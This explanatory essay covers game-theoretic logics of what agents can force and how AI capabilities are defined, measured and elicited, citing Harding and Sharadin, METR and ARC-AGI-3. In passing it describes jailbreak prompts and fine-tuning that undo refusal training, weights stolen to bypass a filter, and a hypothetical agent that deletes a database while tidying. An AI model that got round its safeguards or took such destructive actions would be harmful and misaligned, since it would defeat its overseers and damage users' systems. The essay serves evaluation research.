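The step-by-step procedure for basic ATL works because it can settle each state separately. With uniform strategies, the agent must make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it, even in quite different parts of the game.

The computer scientist Pierre-Yves Schobbens used this fact to show that the problem is NP-hard for strategies without memory, even with a single player and a formula as simple as "eventually *win*". NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm that works in every case. Jamroga explains that the proof turns a well-known logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle lists clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false", and the task is to find values for the variables that satisfy them all. In the game, the player goes through the clauses and declares variables true or false. One correct declaration completes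 a clause, and the player loses if none of the declarations for a clause is correct. All states that concern the same variable look the same to the player, so a uniform strategy must give that variable the same value everywhere. The player therefore has a winning uniform strategy exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Jamroga and Jürgen Dix proved that the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for the full set of ATL formulas. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions.

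Memory makes the problem even harder. An agent that remembers all its observations can keep track of the set of states it might be in, and a game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. Alur and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when every pair of brackets contains a single player, so solving it takes exponential time in the worst case.

When several players with different views have to cooperate, no algorithm can solve the problem in general. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, based on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They showed how to turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game of this kind. In the version that Jamroga sketches, two players can keep the game in good states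 forever if and only if the machine never stops. We could therefore use an algorithm for such games to determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

| What the players see | What they remember | Deciding what they can force, in ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything or nothing | Linear time |
| Part of the state | Nothing | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
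| Part of the state, one player at a time | Everything | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state, players cooperating | Everything | Undecidable |

A team of AI agents that work on different machines and keep complete logs would fall under the last row, at least if the game has no time limit. With a fixed number of steps there are only finitely many strategies, so a program could in principle try them all. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is also decidable for certain games with hierarchical observation, in which the players form a chain and each sees at least as much as the next. Jamroga also warns against reading too much into hardness proofs. They rule out an efficient algorithm that works for all games, but people usually want an answer for one particular game.

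### Strategies simple and cheap enough to use

Even an agent that sees and remembers everything may be unable to use a strategy with ten million special cases. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019) argue that people are unlikely to think of complex plans and bad at carrying them out, and that something similar holds for artificial agents with limited memory. They therefore count only strategies whose complexity is within a set limit.

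These *natural strategies* are the short lists of rules that Aruta, Malvone and colleagues had a language model propose. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last condition is always "true", so some rule always applies. The strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions. If a strategy uses memory, its conditions describe patterns in the history, and its complexity is the total length of those descriptions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k eventually φ means that the members of A have natural strategies with a combined complexity of at most k that bring about φ whatever the others do.

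Take the hidden lock with two tries, and suppose the agent can check whether it has already tried the left door. The winning strategy has two rules:

1. If *tried left*, pick right.
2. If *true*, pick left.

Each condition is one symbol long, so the complexity is 2. A limit of 1 allows only a single rule with the condition "true", which picks the same door both times and fails if that door is locked. So ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤2 eventually *through* is true, but ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤1 eventually *through* is false.

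This measure depends heavily on which facts and moves the game's builder has named. Suppose a screen shows a vault's 20-digit binary code, and the robber enters the whole code in one move. The instruction "Enter what the screen shows" is short in English, but as a list of rules it has more than a million entries, one for each possible code. A language model could easily follow the English instruction, so a low limit on k might exclude strategies that are simple for such a model.

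Limiting the complexity of strategies can also make the computation easier. In *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (2019), Jamroga, Malvone and Murano found that checking natural strategies is usually no harder when agents have partial information than when they see everything.

A strategy may also require more resources than the agent has. In *Modelling and Verifying Abilities of Rational Agents*, Bulling (2010) specified the resources each action uses and asked what agents can achieve with the resources they have. He found that whether agents can achieve a given goal is usually undecidable unless one restricts the setting severely.

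One such restriction is a budget that the agent can use up but never refill. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) combines such a budget with a limit on complexity. One intended application is a delivery drone whose every manoeuvre uses some of its battery. If each try at a door uses one unit, "left, then right" needs a budget of two. Checking what agents without memory can do takes polynomial time if the complexity limit and the budget are fixed in advance, but is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if both are part of the input.

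### When success depends on chance

In the original two-door game, the guard may lock a different door in each round. An agent that chooses its door by tossing a fair coin each round gets through within three rounds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Studying earlier rounds or tossing his own coins does not help the guard, as long as he must lock a door without knowing the agent's current toss.

No strategy guarantees a higher probability. If the guard tosses a fair coin each round to decide which door to lock, the agent picks the locked door half the time, whatever its strategy, and so fails in all three rounds with probability 1/8.

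The agent also has to keep its tosses secret. A guard who can predict its random-number generator will always lock the door the agent is about to try, and the agent's chance of getting through drops from 7/8 to zero.

With n rounds, the agent gets through with probability at least 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 99.9 per cent for ten rounds. With no limit on the number of rounds, the probability is 1, although under any strategy the agent could still fail in every round.

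So there are several standards that a strategy might meet:

- *Sure* ability: the agent has a strategy that reaches the goal in every possible course of play.
- *Almost-sure* ability: the agent has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever the environment does.
- *Threshold* ability, for a given probability p: the agent has a strategy that reaches the goal with probability at least p, whatever the environment does.

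With unlimited rounds, the coin-tossing agent has almost-sure ability but not sure ability. With three rounds, it has threshold ability for every p up to 7/8.

*A survey of stochastic omega regular games* describes one more standard, *limit-sure* ability, which requires that the agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. Suppose an attacker waits outside a system whose guard has a trap that works only once. In each round, the attacker decides whether to attack and, at the same time, the guard decides whether to spring the trap. If the attacker attacks, he gets in unless the guard springs the trap in that round, which catches him. If the guard springs the trap while the attacker is waiting, the trap is gone and the attacker can walk in. If neither acts, they play another round.

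An attacker who attacks with probability 1/100 in each round has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting in. If the guard never springs the trap, the attack eventually succeeds, and if he does spring it, he has only a 1 per cent chance of choosing the round of the attack. Attacking with probability 1/1,000 raises the guarantee to 99.9 per cent. But no strategy achieves probability 1, because an attacker who never attacks may wait forever, and one who might attack in a given round risks meeting the trap in that round.

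For games between two players who both see everything, *Concurrent reachability games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives algorithms that find the states with sure ability in linear time and those with almost-sure or limit-sure ability in quadratic time. Threshold ability is harder to decide. According to *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026), the problem belongs to ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

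A team whose members can all see the same coin toss can act as a single player, so the fast methods still apply. But Luca de Alfaro and Marco Faella proved that if each member has to toss a separate coin, even deciding whether the team has almost-sure ability is NP-complete.

*Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic* (PATL) can express such claims by attaching a probability to the double brackets. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) notes that Chen and Lu proposed model-checking algorithms for PATL in 2007, for players who see everything. If strategies may include coin tosses, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≥7/8 eventually *through* is true in the three-round game, but the same formula with 0.9 is false. With unlimited rounds, the formula is true even when the required probability is 1, which makes it a claim of almost-sure ability. The ordinary ATL formula is enough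 to express sure ability. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) explains that this formula applies to games with chance if one treats every event with a probability above zero as simply possible.

Chance and partial information together make the problem harder than either does alone. For a single agent that remembers everything but sees only part of the state, the problem is EXPTIME-complete without chance. Adding chance makes it undecidable in general for a richer version of PATL, according to the paper on forgetful agents. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore works with strategies that have a fixed memory limit.

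All these guarantees must still hold against every behaviour of the environment. Bulling points out that this can be too pessimistic, because several opponents who cannot communicate may be unable to agree on the most damaging response. He therefore lets the model assign probabilities to the opponents' behaviour. If the guard locks the left door in 80 per cent of games, an agent that has one try and picks the right-hand door gets through with probability 0.8. This figure is only as accurate as the assumption about the guard, and a guard who learns of the agent's habit has good reason to change which door he usually locks.

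*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines the central formula of the logic NatPATL to mean that a group has a strategy of complexity at most k that brings about φ with at least a stated probability. Like a claim of elicited capability, the formula includes a success rate and counts only strategies of limited complexity. But it requires that success rate whatever the environment does, and it can be true of an agent that would never find the strategy.

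## Elicited capability: what a model would do under the right conditions

Elicited capability is what a particular model produces when someone has set it up well, so its definition must specify what the setup may include and which successes count.

### Queries, prompts and the edge of the model

Harding and Sharadin explain the parts of such a definition with the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, an evaluator shows him vases and compares his verdicts with what she already knows about them. Each vase is a *query*, an occasion to show the ability, and the *success condition* is that his verdict matches the facts. The lighting, the time he gets and whether he may touch the glaze are *background conditions*. If the evaluator shows him only Yuan dynasty vases, his results are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that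 the two kinds are alike.

For two-digit addition, a query is a pair of numbers such as (23, 34), and a model succeeds if it outputs their sum. A language model needs text, however, so a *prompting strategy* turns each query into an input, for example:

(x, y) ↦ "What is x + y?"

Another strategy might put two solved sums before the question. The query stays the same, but the model may do better.

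Harding and Sharadin's background conditions include the procedure for choosing each next token, the prompting strategy, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), any instructions the developer inserts and any filters on the output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* adds the budget, such as a limit on tokens or queries. The model itself is then only a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary.

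This boundary is largely a convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests can count as part of the model. If a scaffold links many model calls in a complicated way, they would treat the combined system as a new model. A claim about what an AI agent can do inside a network is therefore often a claim about a model and its scaffold together.

When a developer puts a content filter around a model, it matters whether an evaluation covers the model alone or the model and filter together. If the filter is perfect, the two together cannot produce harmful output. Harding and Sharadin say that the model alone keeps its general ability, which the filter merely masks. In the same way, someone who can break vases keeps that ability when a particular vase is wrapped in thick padding. Both claims are useful, but the claim about the model alone is the relevant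 one if a thief copies the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter.

### The orthodox analysis

One query under one set of conditions is too little to judge whether a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin show why a single success proves little with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model produces. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of correctly answering an addition problem whose answer is one token long, but nobody would say that it can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore require *reliability*, meaning success across a range of suitable queries. How much reliability is enough depends on the capability. For hate speech, they note, even one situation in which a model produces it may be a concern.

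One failure proves little either. Kevin may misjudge a vase because the room is dark or something distracts him, without losing his skill. Cognitive scientists call the underlying skill *competence* and what someone does on a given occasion *performance*, a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites other causes of poor performance: extra demands unrelated to the skill, limits on computation, and interference from other processes in the model.

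Harding and Sharadin point to cases where the same weights give very different results. Models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when a user finds the right "jailbreak" prompt. Researchers considerably raised performance on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the text was split into tokens. In each case, it makes more sense to say that the evaluators got better at bringing out a capability than that the model gained one.

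These considerations lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox analysis*:

*A model can do X if and only if there is a set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries for X.*

They suggest that most people in machine learning have something like this in mind. Elicited capability is defined by adding a budget for finding good conditions.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

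Kevin might sort every vase correctly and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels. Or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin have a similar example for language models. Someone tells a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57. In another version, the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to answer 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

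This happens with real models too. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin report that three rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises, explained much of its success. When researchers wrote examples where these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. GPT-4 did well on a standard set of cause-and-effect questions that it had largely memorised.

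The orthodox analysis has a further weakness, because a prompting strategy can be any function from queries to inputs. Consider this one:

(x, y) ↦ "Repeat this number:" followed by the sum of x and y

If the prompt contains the correct sum, any model that can copy a number will reliably give the right answer. On the orthodox analysis, that model can add, even though the prompt's author did the addition. A cyber evaluation can go wrong in the same way if the scaffold already contains a finished attack and the model only has to start it.

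Harding and Sharadin therefore add *non-coincidence* to reliability and the distinction between competence and performance. Accidental successes should not count as evidence of an ability, so evaluators need a way to identify them. Whether a success is accidental depends on the range of cases. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, Harding and Sharadin would be willing to say that he can detect forgeries. An auctioneer who shows him only vases he has seen before can also rely on him, even though he lacks the general ability.

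### The conditional analysis and its test for "trying"

Their own proposal, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, keeps the search for good background conditions but changes what has to be reliable:

*A model can do X if and only if there is a set of background conditions in which, reliably across the queries for X, if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.*

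As a shorthand, they say that a model "tries" to do X when its output is best explained in this way. An explanation of this kind is good if it predicts what would have happened had the input been different, so they propose a behavioural test. A model's output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters for X.
- The output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that does not matter for X.

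If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, it should give a different answer when 23 is changed to 24, and the same answer when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that is following an instruction to output 57 will still answer 57 when the number changes. A model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 will probably give a different answer to the reworded question.

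A model can be trying to do a task even when it fails. If it answers 58 to the first question and 59 after the change, and still answers 58 when someone rewords the original question, it is trying to add but getting the wrong answer.

The evaluator has to choose the changes carefully. Turning 23 + 34 into 22 + 35 changes both numbers but not their sum, so a perfect adder still answers 57. If the prompt supplies the sum, and that number is updated whenever the pair changes, a model that copies it will pass the test. To tell copying from adding, the evaluator has to change the supplied number and leave the question alone. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that the changes must distinguish X from whatever else the model might be doing.

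### The protocol applied to two-digit addition

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure. For addition, it might go like this:

1. Choose the queries and the success condition, say 200 random pairs of two-digit numbers and the correct sum.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, here three prompting strategies.
3. Run every pair through the model under each strategy.
4. Apply the test for trying, fixed in advance, to each output. Discard the outputs that fail it.
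5. Work out how often the model succeeds among the outputs that remain. If the rate is high enough under at least one strategy, the model can add two-digit numbers.

Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompting strategy | Outputs that count as attempts | Correct attempts | Success rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 150 of 200 | 120 | 80% |
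| Two solved sums, then the question | 196 of 200 | 192 | 98% |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | 0 of 200 | 0 | None |

The second row shows that the model can add. When given only the question, it sometimes did something else, such as continuing the text with more exam questions. The solved sums made the task clear. Harding and Sharadin think that examples in a prompt often work this way, by getting a model to try, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try.

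In the third row, the model is right on about one in 200 questions, because 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57, and the test removes these successes.

The filter can also remove failures that ought to count. Suppose that 30 of the 50 discarded outputs in the first row were wrong sums that changed whenever someone reworded the question. The model may well have been adding, but unreliably. If those 30 count as failed attempts, its success rate falls from 80 per cent to 120 out of 180, or 67 per cent. The filter therefore inflates the success rate of a model whose mistakes are erratic. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the number of attempts shrinks, and evaluators who use their procedure should at least report how many outputs they discarded and why.

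The conditional analysis also leads Harding and Sharadin to compare models under the conditions in which each does best, excluding those in which a model merely repeats what the prompt gave it. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, instead gives every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin don't think this is fair, because the same prompt may hold one model back more than another.

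### What behaviour cannot settle

Harding and Sharadin do not claim that their test always identifies an attempt. If two capabilities produce the same behaviour in all conditions, no change to the input can separate them. Understanding a sentence and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together might be such a pair. For some tasks, an evaluator cannot find any change that should leave the output the same. In translation, for example, almost any change to the source text may require a change in the translation. It can also be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful.

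Even when the test works, a model's behaviour may fit more than one explanation. A model that always answers one too high might be bad at arithmetic, or it might be adding perfectly and then following a hidden instruction to add one. It meets both conditions either way. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may have to examine and alter the model's internal representations to find out which computation it performs.

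Long tasks are also difficult to test because two runs of the same agent on the same network will rarely contain exactly the same commands, so a test that requires identical output would reject nearly all runs. An evaluator could compare more general features instead. For example, if the target machine moves to a new address, an agent attacking it should redirect its commands there, but changing the colour of the login page should make no difference. Harding and Sharadin leave open which test is right for systems that have language models as parts.

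### Lehrer's objection and the model that never tries

*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the modern debate over analyses of this form to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that someone can do a thing when they would do it if they chose to. Later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried". Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in 1968. In the example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them and is unable even to try to take one. Nothing else is in his way, so it is true that he would succeed if he tried, yet he cannot take one.

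Kittle argues that repairing the analysis by requiring that the person can try makes it circular. On the usual view, trying to do something is acting with that aim, so asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. Roderick Chisholm required only that nothing make the attempt causally impossible, which is too weak. In Kittle's counterexample, Kasumi has a 0.01 per cent chance of receiving a phone call saying that she has won a car, but the call never comes. It was causally possible for her to claim the prize, and she would have got it if she had tried, but claiming it was not in her power because she knew nothing about it.

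Mandelkern and his co-authors require that the action be practically available, meaning that the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it, and they hoped this would exclude Larry. Kittle replies that Larry may not know about his phobia, in which case he could weigh up the matter and decide to take a sweet, yet still be unable to try. Kittle presents the general problem as a dilemma. If the extra condition does not capture what it is to be able to try, cases like Larry's remain. If it does, the condition is already an account of ability, and the conditional is superfluous.

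A language model can be in a similar position to Larry. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to produce outputs people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually makes a model try harmful things less often without removing its capability. It makes few changes compared with earlier training, a little more fine-tuning undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. They then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt gets the model to try to produce hate speech. It may still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, even though most people would say it has lost the ability.

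The analysis has trouble with a model that never tries to do X, however one reads the "if". In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the model would be able to do X, whatever X is. So would UNIFORM, whose outputs are never directed at anything. The conditional could instead be about what would happen if the model did try, but Harding and Sharadin doubt that this has a definite answer, given how little they require for something to count as "trying".

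They suggest borrowing the idea of practical availability. For a text-only model, they measure it by the probability that the model produces text that counts as carrying out the action. A model that never produces such text does not have the action available. This deals with the perfectly trained model and UNIFORM, but it makes availability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how high the probability must be for the action to count as available.

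Kittle's charge of circularity has less force here than it does for people. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" to describe an output, and an evaluator can count the outputs that fit that description without first settling what the model is able to do. Kasumi's case also looks different, because she has only one afternoon, whereas an evaluator can run a model 10,000 times from the same starting point. If the model has a 0.01 per cent chance of trying on each run, it has about a 63 per cent chance of trying at least once.

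The other half of Kittle's dilemma, which is harder to dismiss, is that if we must measure how often a model tries anyway, we could just measure how often it succeeds and drop the conditional. But a single success rate hides a difference that matters for safety. Suppose one model always attempts a harmful task and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while another refuses nine times out of ten but succeeds whenever it tries. Both succeed in 10 per cent of runs. If someone removes the second model's refusals without otherwise damaging it, its success rate rises to 100 per cent, while the first model has no refusals to remove. Harding and Sharadin add that needing very little fine-tuning to produce a behaviour is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.

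Kittle makes two further objections to the account by Mandelkern et al., which assesses general abilities under "normal conditions". Sometimes no conditions are normal, and which conditions matter depends on what the speaker has in mind. For example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music, yet both can memorise a pack. Harding and Sharadin avoid the first problem by asking whether there are any suitable conditions, normal or not. Evaluators who report that a model "can" do something still have to state the conditions, since readers may be interested in different ones.

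Kittle also objects that things without minds can do things. An asteroid can cause a mass extinction, though it makes no sense to say that it tries. Harding and Sharadin do not aim to explain every use of "can", so this does not refute them, but it does show that their account leaves out accidental harm. An AI agent that deletes a company's database while trying to tidy it up has done serious damage, though none of its output was directed at causing damage. Evaluators need to know whether a system might cause such accidents, and a test of capabilities as Harding and Sharadin define them would not show this.

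### Capability as a quantity behind the scores

Psychologists who design exams usually do without the idea of trying. They treat ability as a *latent trait*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains and predicts a person's answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe an AI model's capability in this way, as a hidden property that makes success more likely the more of it the model has. In a standard version of *item response theory*, the statistical method behind many modern exams, the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly is:

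P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If a is 1, the probability is about 88 per cent for a question two units easier and about 12 per cent for one two units harder.

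Statisticians usually estimate test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulty together from many test takers' answers, so a model's score may shift when new models are added. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the questions directly. They described increasing levels of demand, starting from 0, for 18 dimensions such as logical reasoning, modelling other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed closely with a five-person panel's. One dimension is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, which helps to separate ability from memorisation.

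Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a dimension as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided that the question demands less on every other dimension. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and an average accuracy of 62 per cent on the relevant questions. Repeating the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times each would lower its average accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. They conclude that ability is a property of the model, while accuracy also depends on the set of questions.

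Their measure also helped to predict results on new questions. Across 15 language models, predictions from the demand ratings were more accurate than those of programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks. A Cambridge-led study of such "ability profiles" appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study found that claims about whether AI can reason contradict each other because they rely on tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

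In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators must say which theory of capability they are using, because a score is evidence of capability only under such a theory. Reporting average accuracy assumes that every question is equally informative and that errors are random noise around a true score. Item response theory allows some questions to be more informative than others. *Cognitive diagnostic models* replace a single ability with a list of skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, though a test taker may slip despite having both skills or guess correctly without them.

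Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same results from seven open language models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks had a higher estimated ability on the one with harder questions. Two theories that split capability into skills also gave different estimates of social reasoning. Under one, poor results in recommending films could only reflect weak social reasoning. Under the other, they could instead reflect a lack of general knowledge, so the scores for social reasoning were much higher.

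All of these theories come from the study of people, and Jo and Wilson point out that AI models break one of their shared assumptions. A person's slips are roughly random, but a model may do systematically better or worse because of the wording, the settings or the earlier conversation. If s, r and g stand for these three effects, the score on question i is closer to:

score = θᵢ + s(wording) + r(settings) + g(context) + random error

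Most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, often written by the same few people, so they cannot separate θᵢ from the effect of the wording. Asking the question in several ways helps only if the effects of the chosen wordings average out to zero. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators report on a published card what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which conditions varied and which stayed fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. They accept that simple averages are convenient for engineers who want to improve a model quickly, but they worry about people later quoting those averages as evidence of progress or safety.

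Evaluators who treat ability as a latent trait must therefore still choose background conditions. An ability of 4.3 is estimated from the model's answers under particular prompts and settings, and a better prompt might raise it. On the conditional analysis, evaluators should look for that prompt, but they can't use the analysis to predict how the model will do on a harder task than the ones they tried.

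The two accounts disagree about a model that refuses every question about explosives. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, item response theory gives the model a very low ability estimate. Under the conditional analysis, the evaluator sets the refusals aside and looks for conditions in which the model does try. Estimating a model's propensities alongside its capabilities is one way to bring the accounts closer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this with 12 models on six benchmarks. They trained one program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the question's capability demands, and gave another program ratings for three propensities as well, including the tendency to answer when unsure. They scored each program on how well it ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The propensity ratings raised the score by an average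 of 0.019 on benchmarks the programs had not seen in training, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. They made no significant difference on benchmarks the programs had seen.

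## How capabilities are elicited, and how well the methods work

To show that a model can do something, an evaluator has to find conditions under which the model does it. This can require anything from a better-worded prompt to weeks of further training. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that change the system least.

| Method | What it does | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
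| Prompting and worked examples | Makes the task clearer, asks for a plan, or puts solved problems before the question | A way to send text to the model |
| Tools | Let the model run commands, execute code or browse the web | The same, plus a safe place to run the commands |
| Scaffolds | Organise a long task: what the model sees at each step, what it can look back on, whether other copies check its work | The same, plus engineering time |
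| Repeated sampling with selection | Collects several attempts and keeps the best | Money for the extra attempts and a way to recognise the best one |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer before it answers or acts | Money, and usually a setting that the developer offers |
| A version trained without refusals | Avoids the habit of declining harmful requests | The developer's cooperation, or the weights |
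| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate demonstrations of the task done well | The weights or a fine-tuning service, and good demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | Has the model attempt the task, scores the attempts and trains it towards those that scored well | Usually the weights, a way to score attempts, and a model that sometimes succeeds |

Even prompting, the method that needs the fewest resources, is hard to use systematically, because a model may react to details that nobody thought important. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

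Scaffolds vary a great deal in complexity. ReAct, one of the simplest, is little more than the basic loop of acting and seeing the result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a more elaborate one called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes only the action with the highest rating. (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own.)

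### Ten tries at 10 per cent

Repeated sampling can make success likely even when a single attempt usually fails. A model that succeeds at a task in 10 per cent of independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 99 per cent chance in 44.

This assumes that 10 per cent is the chance of success on that task. A model that always solves one task in a set of ten and never solves the other nine also scores 10 per cent, and giving it ten attempts at each task would not raise its score.

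Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. An attacker trying to break into a network soon finds out which attempt worked, but a novice with ten different answers to a hard chemistry question may not know which one is right. If he picks one at random, he still has a 10 per cent chance of choosing it.

A second model can choose among an agent's possible actions. In a 2024 study, METR used 8,947 human ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an action. At every step, the agent generated eight possible actions and took the one with the highest predicted rating.

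### How much elicitation adds

METR measured the combined effect of several such improvements. It ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple website and answering questions that required some research. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

In METR's simplest scaffold, the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded at 5 per cent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which had that training, succeeded at 30 per cent. METR's best agent gained about as much when it ran on GPT-4 instead of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR then added better prompts, more tools and the reward model, which together raised the success rate from 30 to 38 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance.

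METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it is not easy to make the model dramatically more capable through elicitation. Elicitation can also easily lower performance. With the same model, two freely available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

The exact figures could be wrong in either direction. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, so better prompts might have achieved some of the gain that came from OpenAI's training. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which did not offer reinforcement learning, so someone with the weights might have got much more out of the model.

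These models are long obsolete, but METR got a similar result in February 2026 with newer ones. It compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned to their own models. It measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

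METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures were surprisingly basic. One task limited how many times the agent could query an unknown function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used up most of its queries with an automated script that did not print the results, so it learned nothing from them.

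METR's tasks may no longer be a good way to compare scaffolds. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly saturated even the expanded set by early 2026. When models already succeed at almost every task, a better scaffold can raise their scores only slightly.

### When the setup holds the model back

Results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzles.

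The cause was largely the benchmark's standard *harness*, another word for a scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

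ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, went on to test a newer model both ways on games that it does not publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
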